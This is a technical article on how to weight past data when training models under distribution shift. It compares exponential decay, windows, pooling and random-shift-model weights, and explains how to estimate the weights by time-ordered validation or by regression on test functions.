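Many changes don't resemble a random walk. For example, a toll starts on a single day, and traffic may slow steadily for years. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) works out how decay and windows respond to both kinds of change. The paper uses the weights to monitor a classifier's accuracy, but the formulas hold for any weighted average.

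Under exponential decay, data from before an abrupt break still have a share θ^s of the total weight after s new periods. This share never reaches zero, whereas a window of W periods contains no old data after W periods. For a fair comparison, we can give the two methods the same effective sample size. Decay with θ = 0.905, the best value for q = 0.01, has an effective sample size of 20 periods, which matches a window of 20 periods.

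| Periods since the break | Old data's share, decay | Old data's share, window of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 15 | 22% | 25% |
| 20 | 14% | 0% |
| 30 | 5% | 0% |

After a break, decay adapts faster at first because it gives the newest periods more weight, and the window's bias becomes smaller than decay's only after about 16 periods. Summed over all forecasts after the break, the squared bias is 5.5 times the squared size of the break for decay and 7.2 times for the window. The window is better when the error long after a break matters most.

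Under a steady trend, a decaying average lags behind the current value by θ/(1 − θ) times the change per period. With θ = 0.905, the lag is 9.5 periods' worth of change, and the forecast for the next period is off by 10.5. A window of W periods lags by (W − 1)/2 periods' worth of change, which is the same when the effective sample sizes match, so neither scheme has an advantage. Both lags last as long as the trend does, which is a reason to include a persistent trend in the model.

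### The best weights when breaks are abrupt

Pesaran and colleagues also derive the best weights when the level jumps once, at a known date and by a known amount. All observations from before the jump get one weight, and all later ones get another. The weights don't decay within the older group because those observations are all equally far from the current level. If there are m_0 old observations and the jump is λ times the standard deviation of the noise, each new observation gets (1 + m_0·λ²) times the weight of an old one.

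On the route where the toll cut the average ride from 20 minutes to 18, the best window combined the 20 new rides with 13 old ones and had an expected squared error of 2.56. The break is a quarter of the 8-minute standard deviation, so λ is 0.25. If the company has 1,000 old rides and can weight them freely, a new ride should count 63.5 times as much as an old one. The old rides together then get 44% of the weight, and the expected squared error falls to 1.79. A window has to discard most of the old rides to limit the bias. Giving all of them small weights also limits the bias and averages out more noise.

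Decay cannot reproduce this step. In one of their comparisons, a break of one standard deviation came ten observations before the end of a 100-observation history. The best weights reduced the mean squared forecast error by 40% relative to equal weights, and using only the ten observations after the break did almost as well. Decay with θ = 0.95 reduced the error by 12%.

With several breaks, the best weights may not be highest for the latest data. Suppose the level was 0.5 standard deviations below its current value for 30 periods, then 1.5 above it for 30, and has been at its current value for 40. By the formula, each observation gets a weight of 0.0136 in the first stretch, 0.0046 in the second and 0.0113 in the latest. The oldest data are too low and the middle data are too high, so a large weight on the oldest data cancels the bias from the middle data. For some sizes of break, some of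 the best weights are negative, which weighted training as usually defined does not allow.

For a single break at an unknown date, Pesaran and colleagues average the best weights over all possible dates, treating each as equally likely. With a long history, the averaged weights hardly depend on the size of the break. With T periods, the k-th latest gets a weight proportional to log(T/(k − 1)), and the latest gets the same weight as the one before it. With 100 periods, the weight halves by the 11th latest period and halves again by about the 33rd. These logarithmic weights decline more slowly with age than exponential ones and have no parameter to estimate.

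They tested the weights on GDP growth in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, which they predicted from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For forecasts one quarter ahead, averaged over the countries, the logarithmic weights reduced the mean squared error by 8.5% compared with equal weights, while training only on data from after the last estimated break increased it by 19%. When they chose the rate of exponential decay for each country by cross-validation, trying many rates on earlier forecasts, the error was 4.4 times that of equal weights. Using the average of the nine rates for every country brought the error to 7.6% below that of equal weights, but for forecasts a year ahead the same approach doubled the error. The search allowed up to 99% of the weight to fall on the latest quarter, which leaves almost no data for fitting a line. Ruling out such extreme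 values before tuning a half-life on a short history is probably wise.

### From averages to models

The random-walk result applies to estimating an average. For models with inputs that vary over time, Pesaran and colleagues find no formula for the best weights under continuous change, so exponential decay is an approximation whose quality depends on the data. Luxenberg and Boyd apply decay to a wide range of models, but they focus on how to compute it and leave open whether it is better than a window.

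For linear models with squared error, updating the model still takes little computation. The weighted loss is a quadratic function of the coefficients, so the company only has to store the numbers that define this function. A model with six coefficients needs 27 of them, 21 for the products of pairs of inputs and six for the products of each input with the duration. When new rides come in, the company multiplies all 27 by the decay factor and adds the products from the new rides. The updated numbers give exactly the same model as training on the full weighted history.

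Other losses, such as absolute error, have no such shortcut. Exact training requires all past data, so the computation grows with every period. To limit this, Luxenberg and Boyd keep a fixed number of recent observations in full and approximate the loss on everything older by a quadratic function of the parameters. In their examples, the fitted models are close to the exact ones. The method needs a convex loss, meaning that every local minimum is also a global minimum, so it does not cover neural networks or decision trees.

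Sampling works with any type of model. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2019), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management*, start from a simple procedure. Whenever a new batch of data arrives, the procedure keeps each item already in the sample with probability θ, adds the whole new batch, and retrains an ordinary unweighted model on the result. An item k batches old is still in the sample with probability θ^k. In their example, θ = e^(−0.058), or about 0.944, which gives a half-life of 12 batches and makes an item 40 batches old a tenth as likely to be in the sample as a new one.

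Sampling adds noise compared with weighting the full history. At this rate, the sample holds about 18 batches' worth of equally weighted data, whereas weighting the full history gives an effective sample size of 34 batches. Sampling therefore loses about half of the information, but it makes the training set smaller and works with any model.

The simple procedure also doesn't control the sample size separately, so the sample grows if the batches grow. Hentschel and colleagues offer two remedies. The first also samples from the new data to reach a target size, but it requires the average batch size to be constant and known. The second keeps the sample at or below a maximum size even if data arrive irregularly. Under either method, the sample shrinks if new data stop arriving, and Hentschel and colleagues suggest treating the shrinkage as a signal to keep the current model instead of retraining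 it.

Their main argument against windows is that old patterns can return after a holiday or a market shock. They cite Twitter data in which a window missed almost a quarter of the top influencers because they had temporarily stopped posting. Decay protects against this only if the interruption is short compared with the half-life. After ten half-lives, an example has about a thousandth of its original weight. Prati and de Faria also point out that weighting by age alone treats a returning pattern like a new one.

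Decay also makes training a moving target. Ul Abrar, Michelusi and Larsson (2026), in *Distributed Optimization with Streaming Data*, study networks of devices that have time for only a few training steps between one arrival of data and the next. They write the weighted loss as a running update:

new loss = (1 − β_t)·old loss + β_t·loss on the latest data.

Setting β_t = 1/t gives pooling, and a constant β_t gives exponential decay once the history is long. Under pooling, each arrival changes the weighted loss less than the one before, and the part of the training error that comes from tracking the minimum of this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Under decay or a window, the latest data always have about the same influence, so this error generally stays above some floor. Ul Abrar and colleagues measure error as the distance to the model that minimises the weighted loss. With pooling, this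 model may itself be out of date, so a smaller error is not a reason to prefer pooling. The error floor does mean that fast decay needs more computation per period.

The update also allows schedules between the two schemes. Ul Abrar and colleagues suggest starting with a constant β_t and then letting it fall towards 1/t, which suits a process that settles down. For a random walk, β_t should instead start close to 1/t, as in pooling, and later become constant. With q = 0.01, the best values start at 1, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26 and then level off at 0.095.

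### A test on simulated time series

In *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting* (2023), Liu, Godahewa and colleagues tested decay with LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They simulated three datasets of 2,000 series each and trained one model on all the series in a dataset. In the first dataset, one process suddenly replaces another. In the second, one process blends into the other over time (incremental drift). In the third, the data switch back and forth, with the new process increasingly likely (gradual drift). The exponential weights are multiplied by 0.9 for each observation further back, a value they chose in preliminary experiments, and the linear weights fall by a constant amount. The table shows the root mean squared error, averaged over the series.

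| Training data and weights | Sudden | Incremental | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equal | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| All, linear | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| All, exponential | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Last 200, equal | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Last 200, linear | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Last 200, exponential | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Of these, exponential weights on the full history worked best for sudden and incremental drift. A window of 200 observations worked better for gradual drift, possibly because both processes remain active and weights with a half-life of under seven observations adapt too closely to each switch between them.

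However, something other than the weights must have influenced these results. After 200 steps at a factor of 0.9, an observation has less than a billionth of its original weight, so the two exponential versions should produce almost the same model, but their errors differ by 14% for sudden drift and 21% for incremental drift. Liu and colleagues tuned the LightGBM settings by grid search, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of model mattered more than the weights. Simple statistical models fitted to each series separately, including classical exponential smoothing, had lower average errors than all six LightGBM versions on all three datasets. The simulated series came from a simple autoregressive process, which favours such models.

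The lowest errors, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.72, came from a method that combines forecasts from models trained on the last 200 observations with forecasts from models trained on the full history. It adjusts the mix after every forecast based on the latest error, while the LightGBM models are retrained only every 50 observations. Some of its advantage may therefore come from adapting between retrainings, which a fixed half-life cannot do.

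## When does a random shift model favour each scheme?

The random-walk result gives the best weights for tracking a single average. A predictive model depends on many averages at once, and if each drifted at its own rate, no single set of period weights would suit them all. The random shift model avoids this problem by assuming that the whole distribution shifts at random, with every average drifting equally fast relative to its own spread. The best weights can then match pooling, exponential decay, recent-only training or a mixture, depending on how long the shifts last and how much data each period holds.

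Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, developed the model for several related datasets, building on their earlier work on a single dataset. The model is meant for changes with many small causes. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, give the example of predicting the risk of heart disease in California from data collected in 2015. By 2025, economic, social and biological changes had altered the population in more ways than anyone could measure one by one, so Zhang and Rothenhäusler treat the combined effect as random. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, had already modelled changes between time periods as random when studying where to place asylum seekers.

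### Building the model

The construction has four steps:

1. Start with a parent distribution P_0 of inputs and outputs together, which nobody observes directly. Divide the possible examples into m cells that each have probability 1/m under P_0.
2. For every period t and every cell j, draw a random cell weight W_j^t. Cell weights are positive, have mean 1 and are independent from one cell to another.
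3. Make the probability of each cell in period t proportional to its cell weight. Within a cell, leave the distribution as it is under P_0.
4. Draw the n_t examples of period t independently from the resulting distribution P_t.

Cell weights describe how the world changes, whereas the period weights β_k are the trainer's choice.

In taxi data, one cell might hold Friday evening rides from Midtown to Brooklyn that cover five to six miles and take 40 to 45 minutes. If its weight is 1.3 in some month, these rides are about 30% more common that month than under the parent distribution. Because a cell fixes the duration as well as the inputs, the model covers both input changes and relationship changes. If the cells with long durations gain weight on a route, rides on that route become slower. This could not happen under covariate shift, where the ratio of new to old probabilities depends only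 on the inputs.

Time enters the model in step 2, where a cell's weights may be correlated across periods. A type of ride that is unusually common in one month can therefore stay common in the next.

### Every average shifts by the same factor

Take any quantity f that we could average in every period, such as the distance of a ride, or an indicator that equals 1 if the ride took more than 20 minutes. Jeong and Rothenhäusler call it a test function. Subtract its parent mean, so that f averages zero under P_0, and let f_j be its average within cell j. The mean of f under P_t is then

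Σ_j W_j·f_j / Σ_j W_j ≈ (1/m)·Σ_j (W_j − 1)·f_j.

The terms of the sum on the right are independent and have mean zero, so the variance of the whole expression is Var(W)/m times the average of f_j². When the cells are narrow, f barely varies within any of them, and the average of f_j² is close to the variance of f under the parent distribution. A sample of n examples adds the usual sampling error. In the form that Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, use, the result is

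variance of the sample mean of f ≈ (1/n + Var(W)/m)·Var_0(f),

where Var_0 is the variance under the parent distribution. With many cells and many examples, the sample mean also has an approximately normal distribution. This is the distributional central limit theorem.

The first factor on the right does not depend on f, so the typical shift, measured in standard deviations of the quantity itself, is the same for the average distance, the share of Friday rides, the average duration and every other average with a finite variance. The actual shifts still differ from one average to another, and the shifts of uncorrelated quantities are nearly independent.

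Only the ratio Var(W)/m matters, so we don't need to know what the cells are, and we can set Var(W) to 1 and let m alone express the strength of the shifts, with a smaller m for stronger shifts. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, call the division into cells a device and suggest treating the theorem itself as the definition of the model. Suppose ride durations have a standard deviation of 8 minutes and m is 400. The true monthly average then typically lies 8/√400 = 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, from its parent value. With the same m, if distances have a standard deviation of 3 miles, the true average distance typically lies 0.15 miles from its parent value.

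Averages within small groups shift more. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that for a group with a share p of the data, the variance of the shift in its mean output is larger by a factor of 1/p. In a neighbourhood with 4% of the rides and the same spread of durations as the whole dataset, the average duration typically shifts by 2 minutes. The sampling variance also grows by a factor of 1/p, because a sample of n rides contains only about p·n from that neighbourhood. The ratio of shift variance to sampling variance is therefore the same for every group.

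This balance is the noise ratio, r = m/n. With Var(W) = 1, it equals the sampling variance of a period's average divided by the variance of its random shift. If m is 400, r is 1 for a company with 400 rides a month, 0.2 for one with 2,000 and 0.0004 for one with a million. Jeong and Rothenhäusler study datasets so large that r is nearly zero. Jeong and colleagues let m and n grow together so that r stays fixed. They point out that setting r to zero would often make the method put most of the weight on the latest period, even if that period had few examples.

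The theorem also describes how periods relate to one another. For two test functions f and g and two different periods s and t,

covariance of the two sample means ≈ Cov(W^s, W^t)/m · Cov_0(f, g).

The periods enter only through the first factor and the functions only through the second, so if two months have strongly correlated shifts in distance, their shifts in duration must be equally strongly correlated. Jeong and colleagues call the independence of the cells a strong assumption. The New York toll, for instance, raised speeds on a whole class of rides together, which would almost never happen if cell weights were independent. In support of the assumption, they cite the replication studies examined in *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024). Jeong and colleagues propose the model only for the changes that remain after a user has accounted for trends, seasons and known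 breaks.

### The error of weighted training

Jeong and colleagues apply the model to periods in time and call their method RIDER, for "risk minimization under dynamically evolving regimes". Let W_target be the weight of a cell in the target period, W_k its weight k periods ago counting from there, and r_k = m/n_k. Their main result is that weighted training has an expected excess risk of about

(μ/2m) · [ E(W_target − Σ_k β_k·W_k)² + Σ_k β_k²·r_k ].

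The factor μ, called problem difficulty, depends on the model type and the parent distribution. Only the expression in square brackets depends on the period weights.

The first term in the brackets is the variation between distributions that remains after weighting. It is small if the weighted mixture of past periods resembles the target period in each cell. The second term is the sampling error, which equals m divided by the effective sample size, counted in examples.

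The formula follows from the theorem. To a first approximation, the error in a trained model's parameters is the gap between the target period's average and the weighted past average of one test function, the influence of each example on the parameters. By the theorem, the variance of this gap is the bracket divided by m, times the variance of the test function. Near its minimum the expected loss is quadratic in the parameters, so the excess risk is half the squared error times the curvature of the loss. Averaging gives the formula with μ = trace(H⁻¹V), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss and V is the covariance matrix of single-example gradients.

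In their printed theorem, Jeong and colleagues multiply the excess risk by √m to obtain a stable limit. The correct factor is m, which they use in their proof and which Jeong and Rothenhäusler use in the matching result. The excess risk is quadratic in the parameter errors, which are of order 1/√m, so it is of order 1/m. Both papers also omit the factor ½ from the quadratic approximation. Neither difference changes the best weights.

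For a linear regression with p coefficients and a constant error variance σ², μ/2 is p·σ². With six coefficients, errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes and m = 400, μ/(2m) is 0.375. A bracket of 0.6 then gives an excess risk of about 0.23, on top of a squared error of 25 that no linear model could avoid, so even the best choice of weights can't improve predictions much. Weighting can help more in models with more parameters, because μ grows with the number of parameters.

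We can use this formula to compare weights directly because, unlike the worst-case bounds for drifting data, it gives the expected excess risk itself, at least in the limit of large m and n. It also differs from those bounds in that random shifts partly cancel when we average over periods. Jin and Rothenhäusler describe these shifts as a source of variance, which pooling datasets reduces.

The derivation also requires a smooth loss, a single best set of parameters and an invertible matrix H. Decision trees don't meet these conditions, and large neural networks usually don't either. Jeong and colleagues still use their weights with both kinds of model, but in those cases the formula is a heuristic.

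### An example with two periods

Suppose the cell weights follow a first-order autoregression, or AR(1) process:

W_t − 1 = φ·(W_{t−1} − 1) + ε_t,

where φ lies between 0 and 1 and the shocks ε_t are independent with mean zero. With φ = 0.8, a type of ride that is 10% more common than normal this month will on average be 8% more common than normal next month. The correlation between cell weights h periods apart is φ^h.

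The company has two past periods of equal size. It gives the latest a weight of β and the earlier one 1 − β. With Var(W) = 1, the bracket becomes

1 + β² + (1 − β)² − 2βφ − 2(1 − β)φ² + 2β(1 − β)φ + r·(β² + (1 − β)²).

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = [(1 − φ²) + r] / [2·(1 − φ + r)].

The table shows the best weight for φ = 0.8 and the value of the bracket under three schemes.

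| Noise ratio r | Best weight on latest period | Bracket, best weights | Bracket, recent-only | Bracket, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.396 | 0.400 | 0.460 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.528 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.949 | 1.400 | 0.960 |

As r goes to infinity, the best weight falls to 0.50. Recent-only training has a smaller error than equal weights only if r is below 0.12, which with m = 400 means more than about 3,300 rides a month. Recent-only training raises the excess risk by 47% when r is 1, whereas equal weights raise it by only 16% even when there is no sampling error.

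The table also shows how much keeping the older period helps. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025) derive a formula for how much an additional dataset lowers the excess risk when all datasets get their best weights. The proportional reduction is the squared correlation between target minus current data and additional data minus current data, where the data include their sampling noise. In the example, adding the second period lowers the excess risk by 1% for r = 0, 12% for r = 0.2 and 32% for r = 1.

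### Pooling: much noise, or shifts that do not last

If r is very large, only the sampling term matters. Minimising Σ_k β_k²·r_k over weights that sum to one makes β_k proportional to 1/r_k, and therefore to n_k, so

β_k = n_k/N.

These are the weights of pooling.

Equal weights can also be best when the company has unlimited data. If φ = 0, the shifts in different periods are independent, and with Var(W) = 1 and no sampling error the bracket is

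1 + Σ_k β_k².

The 1 comes from the target period's own shift, which nobody can predict. The sum is smallest when all K periods have weight 1/K, which makes the bracket 1 + 1/K. With twelve months of data the bracket is 1.08, compared with 2 for recent-only training. For example, each month might have its own mixture of weather, road works and events, none of which carries over to the next. Last month is then no more like next month than any earlier month is, and averaging over many months cancels their peculiarities.

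Large differences between periods are therefore a reason to discount old data only if they persist. A company that sees big changes from one month to the next and so trains only on the latest month could almost double its excess risk.

With independent shifts and some sampling error, the best β_k is proportional to 1/(1 + r_k), which lies between equal weight per example and equal weight per period. Suppose one month has 2,000 rides and another has 400, with r_k equal to 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second. The best weights are then 0.625 and 0.375. Pooling would give the larger month 0.83, which is too much, because a month's random shift does not shrink when the month supplies more rides. Jeong and Rothenhäusler point out that independent shifts lead to random-effects meta-analysis, a standard way to combine studies whose true effects vary, and this method uses the same weights.

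### Recent-only training: lasting shifts and plenty of data

Now let the shifts follow the AR(1) process and let r be zero. The best prediction of a cell's weight in the target period is

φ·W_1 + (1 − φ)·1.

Given W_1, the older cell weights add nothing. But we can't put the remaining weight of 1 − φ on the parent distribution directly, because we have no data from it. The average over many past periods is a good substitute, since their shifts cancel. This gives the weights that Jeong and colleagues derive:

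β_k = φ·I(k = 1) + (1 − φ)/K,

where I(k = 1) is 1 for the latest period and 0 for all others. With φ = 0.8 and four periods, the weights are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. As K grows, the even share of each period goes to zero, but the shares together still make up 1 − φ of the weight, a fifth in this case.

The even spread is exact only for two periods or in the limit of a very long history. With four periods, the exact weights from latest to oldest are 0.88, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08. The oldest period gets more weight than the two in the middle because it is the least correlated with the latest, so it provides more information about the parent distribution. Using the exact weights makes little practical difference, as it lowers the bracket only from 0.391 to 0.390.

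The bracket is 2(1 − φ) for recent-only training and 1 − φ² for the best weights on a very long history. Recent-only training therefore has 2/(1 + φ) times the excess risk of the best weights, a factor of 2 for φ = 0, 1.11 for φ = 0.8 and 1.03 for φ = 0.95. It is a good approximation if shifts last for many periods and every period has ample data. It is optimal only if φ = 1, which makes the cell weights a random walk. Jeong and Rothenhäusler give a random walk as an example of shifts over time, though it can't continue forever because cell weights have to stay positive.

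In the second example from Jeong and colleagues, each cell weight is the average of the previous two plus a random shock. Without sampling error, the best weights are one half for each of the latest two periods, so a window of length two is optimal. The best weights don't have to fall with age, because Jeong and colleagues require only that the covariance between two periods depends on the time between them. If some monthly shifts recur every year, the covariance between months a year apart can be high, so last December may deserve more weight than October when the company trains a model for December.

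The forecast horizon matters for an AR(1) process, though not for a random walk. The best prediction h periods ahead puts a weight of φ^h on the latest period and spreads the rest evenly over all periods, including the latest. With φ = 0.8, a model for use six months from now should put 26% of its weight on the latest month, plus that month's equal share of the other 74%. A company that rarely retrains its model should therefore weight past periods more evenly than one that retrains every month.

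### Exponential decay: a mixture of lasting and passing shifts

Real shifts may be of both kinds. A new bus line changes travel for years, and a month of heavy snow changes it for a month. Adding independent one-period shifts to an AR(1) process produces an ARMA(1,1) process, in which the shock of the previous period also appears directly:

W_t − 1 = φ·(W_{t−1} − 1) + ε_t − θ·ε_{t−1}.

Here θ lies between 0 and φ, and it is larger when passing shifts make up more of the variation. To predict the next cell weight, write F_t for the forecast of W_t − 1. The latest shock is the part of the latest cell weight that the previous forecast missed, so ε_{t−1} = (W_{t−1} − 1) − F_{t−1}. Substituting this gives

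F_t = (φ − θ)·(W_{t−1} − 1) + θ·F_{t−1}.

Repeating the substitution shows that the cell weight from k periods ago has a coefficient of (φ − θ)·θ^(k−1). These coefficients decay exponentially and add up to (φ − θ)/(1 − θ). The rest of the weight belongs to the parent distribution, and spreading it evenly gives Jeong and colleagues' third case:

β_k = (1/K)·(1 − φ)/(1 − θ) + (φ − θ)·θ^(k−1).

The decay factor is θ, so the decay rate depends on both how much of the variation is temporary and how long the rest persists. If temporary shifts are common, the latest period is an unreliable guide, and the weights should decay slowly.

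Take φ = 0.9 and θ = 0.7. These values describe cell weights in which about 36% of the variance persists from period to period with a correlation of 0.9, and the other 64% lasts only one period. The evenly spread share is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.7), exactly one third, no matter how long the history is. The other two thirds decay with a half-life of 1.9 periods. With twelve months of data, the latest month gets 23% of the weight and the oldest six months together get 24%. Under pure exponential decay with the same θ, these shares would be 30% and 11%. (The formula is exact only for a long history. With twelve periods its weights add up to 0.99, and these percentages are rescaled.)

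The next table compares the schemes for these values of φ and θ, a long history, Var(W) = 1 and no sampling error.

| Scheme | Bracket |
|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.83 |
| Exponential decay, θ = 0.7 | 0.87 |
| Equal weights | 1.00 |
| Recent-only training | 1.36 |

Leaving out the even share makes the result only 5% worse. Recent-only training is by far the worst of the four, even with unlimited data in every period, because it fits the model to the latest month's temporary shifts.

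The even share disappears only when φ = 1. The weights are then (1 − θ)·θ^(k−1), the same as for a random walk observed with noise, with α = 1 − θ. If φ is below 1, conditions tend to return to those of the parent distribution, so data from the distant past still have some value for estimating what is normal, but exponential decay on its own gives those data almost no weight.

### How sampling error turns one scheme into another

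Jeong and colleagues derive their second and third cases without sampling error. Adding it to the second case leads to the third. The sampling term r·Σ_k β_k² in the bracket is exactly what we would get if every past cell weight also contained an independent one-period shift with variance r. AR(1) shifts with a noise ratio of r therefore have the same best weights as ARMA(1,1) shifts without sampling error, where θ is the solution below 1 of

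θ + 1/θ = [(1 − φ²) + r·(1 + φ²)] / (φ·r).

So exponential decay can be the right choice even if no real shift is temporary, because small samples contain chance patterns that, like temporary shifts, last only one period.

The table shows the best weights on a long history for φ = 0.8. The number of rides again assumes m = 400.

| Rides per month | r | Decay factor θ | Half-life | Share that decays | Share spread evenly |
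|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | all on latest | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

As r grows further, θ approaches φ and the evenly spread share approaches one, which is pooling.

As with a random walk, the best half-life depends on the amount of data as well as the drift, which is the same in every row. A company that trains one model on all rides and another on a rare type, such as airport rides, may therefore need a longer half-life for the second, even if the shifts are equally strong in both datasets.

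All of these weights combine an even share for every period, an extra share for the latest period and a share that decays exponentially. The unknowns are θ and the sizes of the three shares, any two of which determine the third. Jeong and colleagues either choose these unknowns by cross-validation or use test functions to estimate each period's weight separately.

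## How are period weights estimated from data?

Nobody can observe cell weights, so the company has to infer good period weights from its past records. It can use either of Jeong and colleagues' two methods, validation or regression.

### Choosing a mixture by validation

The parametric route uses weights of the form

β_k = α_1/K + α_2·I(k = 1) + α_3·θ^(k−1) / (1 + θ + … + θ^(K−1)),

where the shares α_1, α_2 and α_3 are non-negative and sum to one. Setting one share to 1 gives equal weights, recent-only training or exponential decay. With ten periods, shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and a half-life of two periods, the latest period gets 40% of the weight, the one before it 15% and the oldest 2.8%.

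The company can choose the settings as follows:

1. List candidate values for the number of periods K, the shares and the half-life.
2. Pick a past month that has enough earlier months for the largest K. For each candidate, train a model on the preceding K months with the candidate's weights and measure its loss on the chosen month.
3. Repeat this for other past months and average each candidate's losses.
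4. Apply the weights with the lowest average loss to the latest K months and train the final model.

Jeong and colleagues used this approach on Yearbook, a task in the Wild-Time benchmark that involves predicting gender from American high-school portraits. They tried windows of 10 and 20 periods, half-lives of 2, 4, 6 and 8 periods, and values of α_1 and α_2 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Since α_3 can't be negative, only 21 of the 36 pairs of shares are possible, which makes 2 × 21 × 4 = 168 settings. Only 131 of these give distinct weights, because the half-life has no effect when α_3 is zero and the window has no effect on recent-only training.

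Even so, validating on 12 periods would take 1,572 training runs. Jeong and colleagues kept each run small by using the output of an existing network's last hidden layer as fixed inputs and training only a small network on top.

### Why validation has to follow time order

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't work for choosing period weights because it splits the data at random. If the company splits the rides from all past months this way, the validation rides come from the same mixture of months as the pooled training data, so pooling has the lowest expected validation loss however fast the data drift.

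Validating only on rides held out from the latest month has the opposite fault and can give that month too much weight. Suppose there are two past months, monthly shifts don't last, and the noise ratio is 0.2. Equal weights are then best for predicting next month, but this validation would give the latest month 92% of the weight because the held-out rides share its temporary shift. Zhang and Rothenhäusler face a similar problem when they adapt a model to a new population. Validation on the old population doesn't show how much to adjust the model, so they calculate the amount from a formula.

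Each validation month must therefore come after all the data used to train the model being tested. The gap between the training data and the validation month should also match the delay before the model is used. If the company needs three months to put a model into service, it should skip three months in validation.

It is less clear how many past months to validate on. With only a few, luck can decide the result, but older months may no longer be representative. Han and colleagues' adaptive window can set the number of months for each comparison between two candidates. Their knockout tournament needs 130 comparisons for 131 candidates.

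The random shift model gives a reason to use a longer history for validation than for training. Since the covariance between two periods depends only on the time between them, the best weight for data of a given age stays the same while the data change. Rides from 2015 may be useless for predicting durations in 2026 but still help show whether a half-life of two months works better than a half-life of eight months.

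### Regression on test functions

The second route does not require training any models until the weights are known. Because all averages drift equally fast under the random shift model, weights that predict a few of them well are also good weights for training. The company picks L test functions and calculates the average A_{t,ℓ} of each test function ℓ in each period t. It then minimises

Σ_t Σ_ℓ ( A_{t,ℓ} − Σ_k β_k·A_{t−k,ℓ} )²

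over non-negative weights that sum to one, where t runs over all past periods with at least K periods before them. This is a linear regression with one row for each test function in each of those periods and one coefficient for each age.

Each expected squared gap is proportional to the bracket from the excess-risk formula, plus a term for the sampling error in A_{t,ℓ}. Because the weights sum to one, this term is the same for all weights and doesn't affect the choice. The sampling error in the earlier averages does depend on the weights, and it penalises uneven weights by the right amount, so the company doesn't need to know m or the noise ratio. But the averages must come from as many examples per period as the training data. If the company averages over a million rides a month and then trains on samples of 10,000, the estimated weights will be too concentrated.

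Suppose June is the latest month and the company wants weights for three months of data. It treats June as the target and uses two test functions, distance and duration.

| Month | Average distance, miles | Average duration, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| June | 3.30 | 18.4 |
| May | 3.30 | 18.0 |
| April | 3.00 | 18.4 |
| March | 2.70 | 17.6 |

June matches May in distance and April in duration. March is too low on both and gets no weight. If May gets weight β and April gets 1 − β, the weighted averages differ from June's distance by 0.30·(1 − β) miles and from its duration by 0.4·β minutes. The sum of the squared differences, 0.09·(1 − β)² + 0.16·β², is smallest at β = 0.36.

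This answer depends on the units. If the company recorded durations in seconds, May's weight would be almost zero. To avoid this, it should first divide each test function by its standard deviation in the pooled data. With standard deviations of 3 miles and 8 minutes, the gaps become 0.10·(1 − β) and 0.05·β, and the best β is 0.80.

The two test functions are also correlated, because longer rides take more time. If the correlation is 0.8, the company minimises x² − 1.6·x·y + y², where x and y are the two standardised gaps, and β becomes 0.68. With more test functions, the company can multiply them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, estimated from the pooled data. This makes them uncorrelated with unit variance, as the theory requires.

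Each estimated weight applies to data of a certain age, not to a particular month. To train a model for July, the company gives June's data a weight of 0.68, May's 0.32 and April's zero.

Scaling matters here because no mixture of the three earlier months reproduces June's averages exactly. If they had been 3.15 miles and 18.08 minutes, weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would have matched both in any units.

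### How many averages the regression needs

In practice, two test functions and one target month are far too few. Jeong and Rothenhäusler study a version of the regression that allows negative weights, with large datasets and a single target. They show that the usual t-tests and F-tests for regression coefficients apply, with L − K + 1 degrees of freedom. The example has zero degrees of freedom, so the error can't be estimated. In one application, they approximated gene activity in one brain region by a mixture of four other tissues, using 1,000 test functions. The weights were 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.00, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, precise enough to rule out equal weights.

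For two past periods with φ = 0.8 and a noise ratio of 0.2, the best weight on the latest period is 0.70. With ten uncorrelated test functions and one target month, the estimate of this weight has a standard error of about 0.3, and the resulting model is on average worse than one trained with equal weights. The regression needs more than 20 uncorrelated test functions to do better than equal weights. Using more target months also helps, but less than adding the same number of independent rows would, because neighbouring months share data.

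Under Proposition 1 of Jeong and colleagues, the estimated weights achieve, in the limit, the same bracket as the best possible weights. The result assumes the random shift model, periods of equal size, and uncorrelated test functions with unit variance. It also requires either that the number of test functions goes to infinity, or that the number of periods does and the covariance between distant periods fades to zero. The covariance fades for AR(1) shifts with φ below 1, but not for a random walk. If there is any sampling error, the best weights are unique, so the estimated weights approach them too.

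The proposition gives no error bound for a finite history. Its proof also lets the number of examples per period go to infinity before the number of test functions does, so the proposition doesn't justify using thousands of test functions on periods with five examples each.

### Many short periods

Jeong and colleagues used periods of about that size to predict stock-market volatility, with four or five trading days in each week. They used windows of 26 to 78 weeks and four inputs as test functions. They took the latest half of each window as targets, so a 52-week window gave 104 rows (26 target weeks times four test functions) for estimating 52 weights, and such a regression can easily fit noise.

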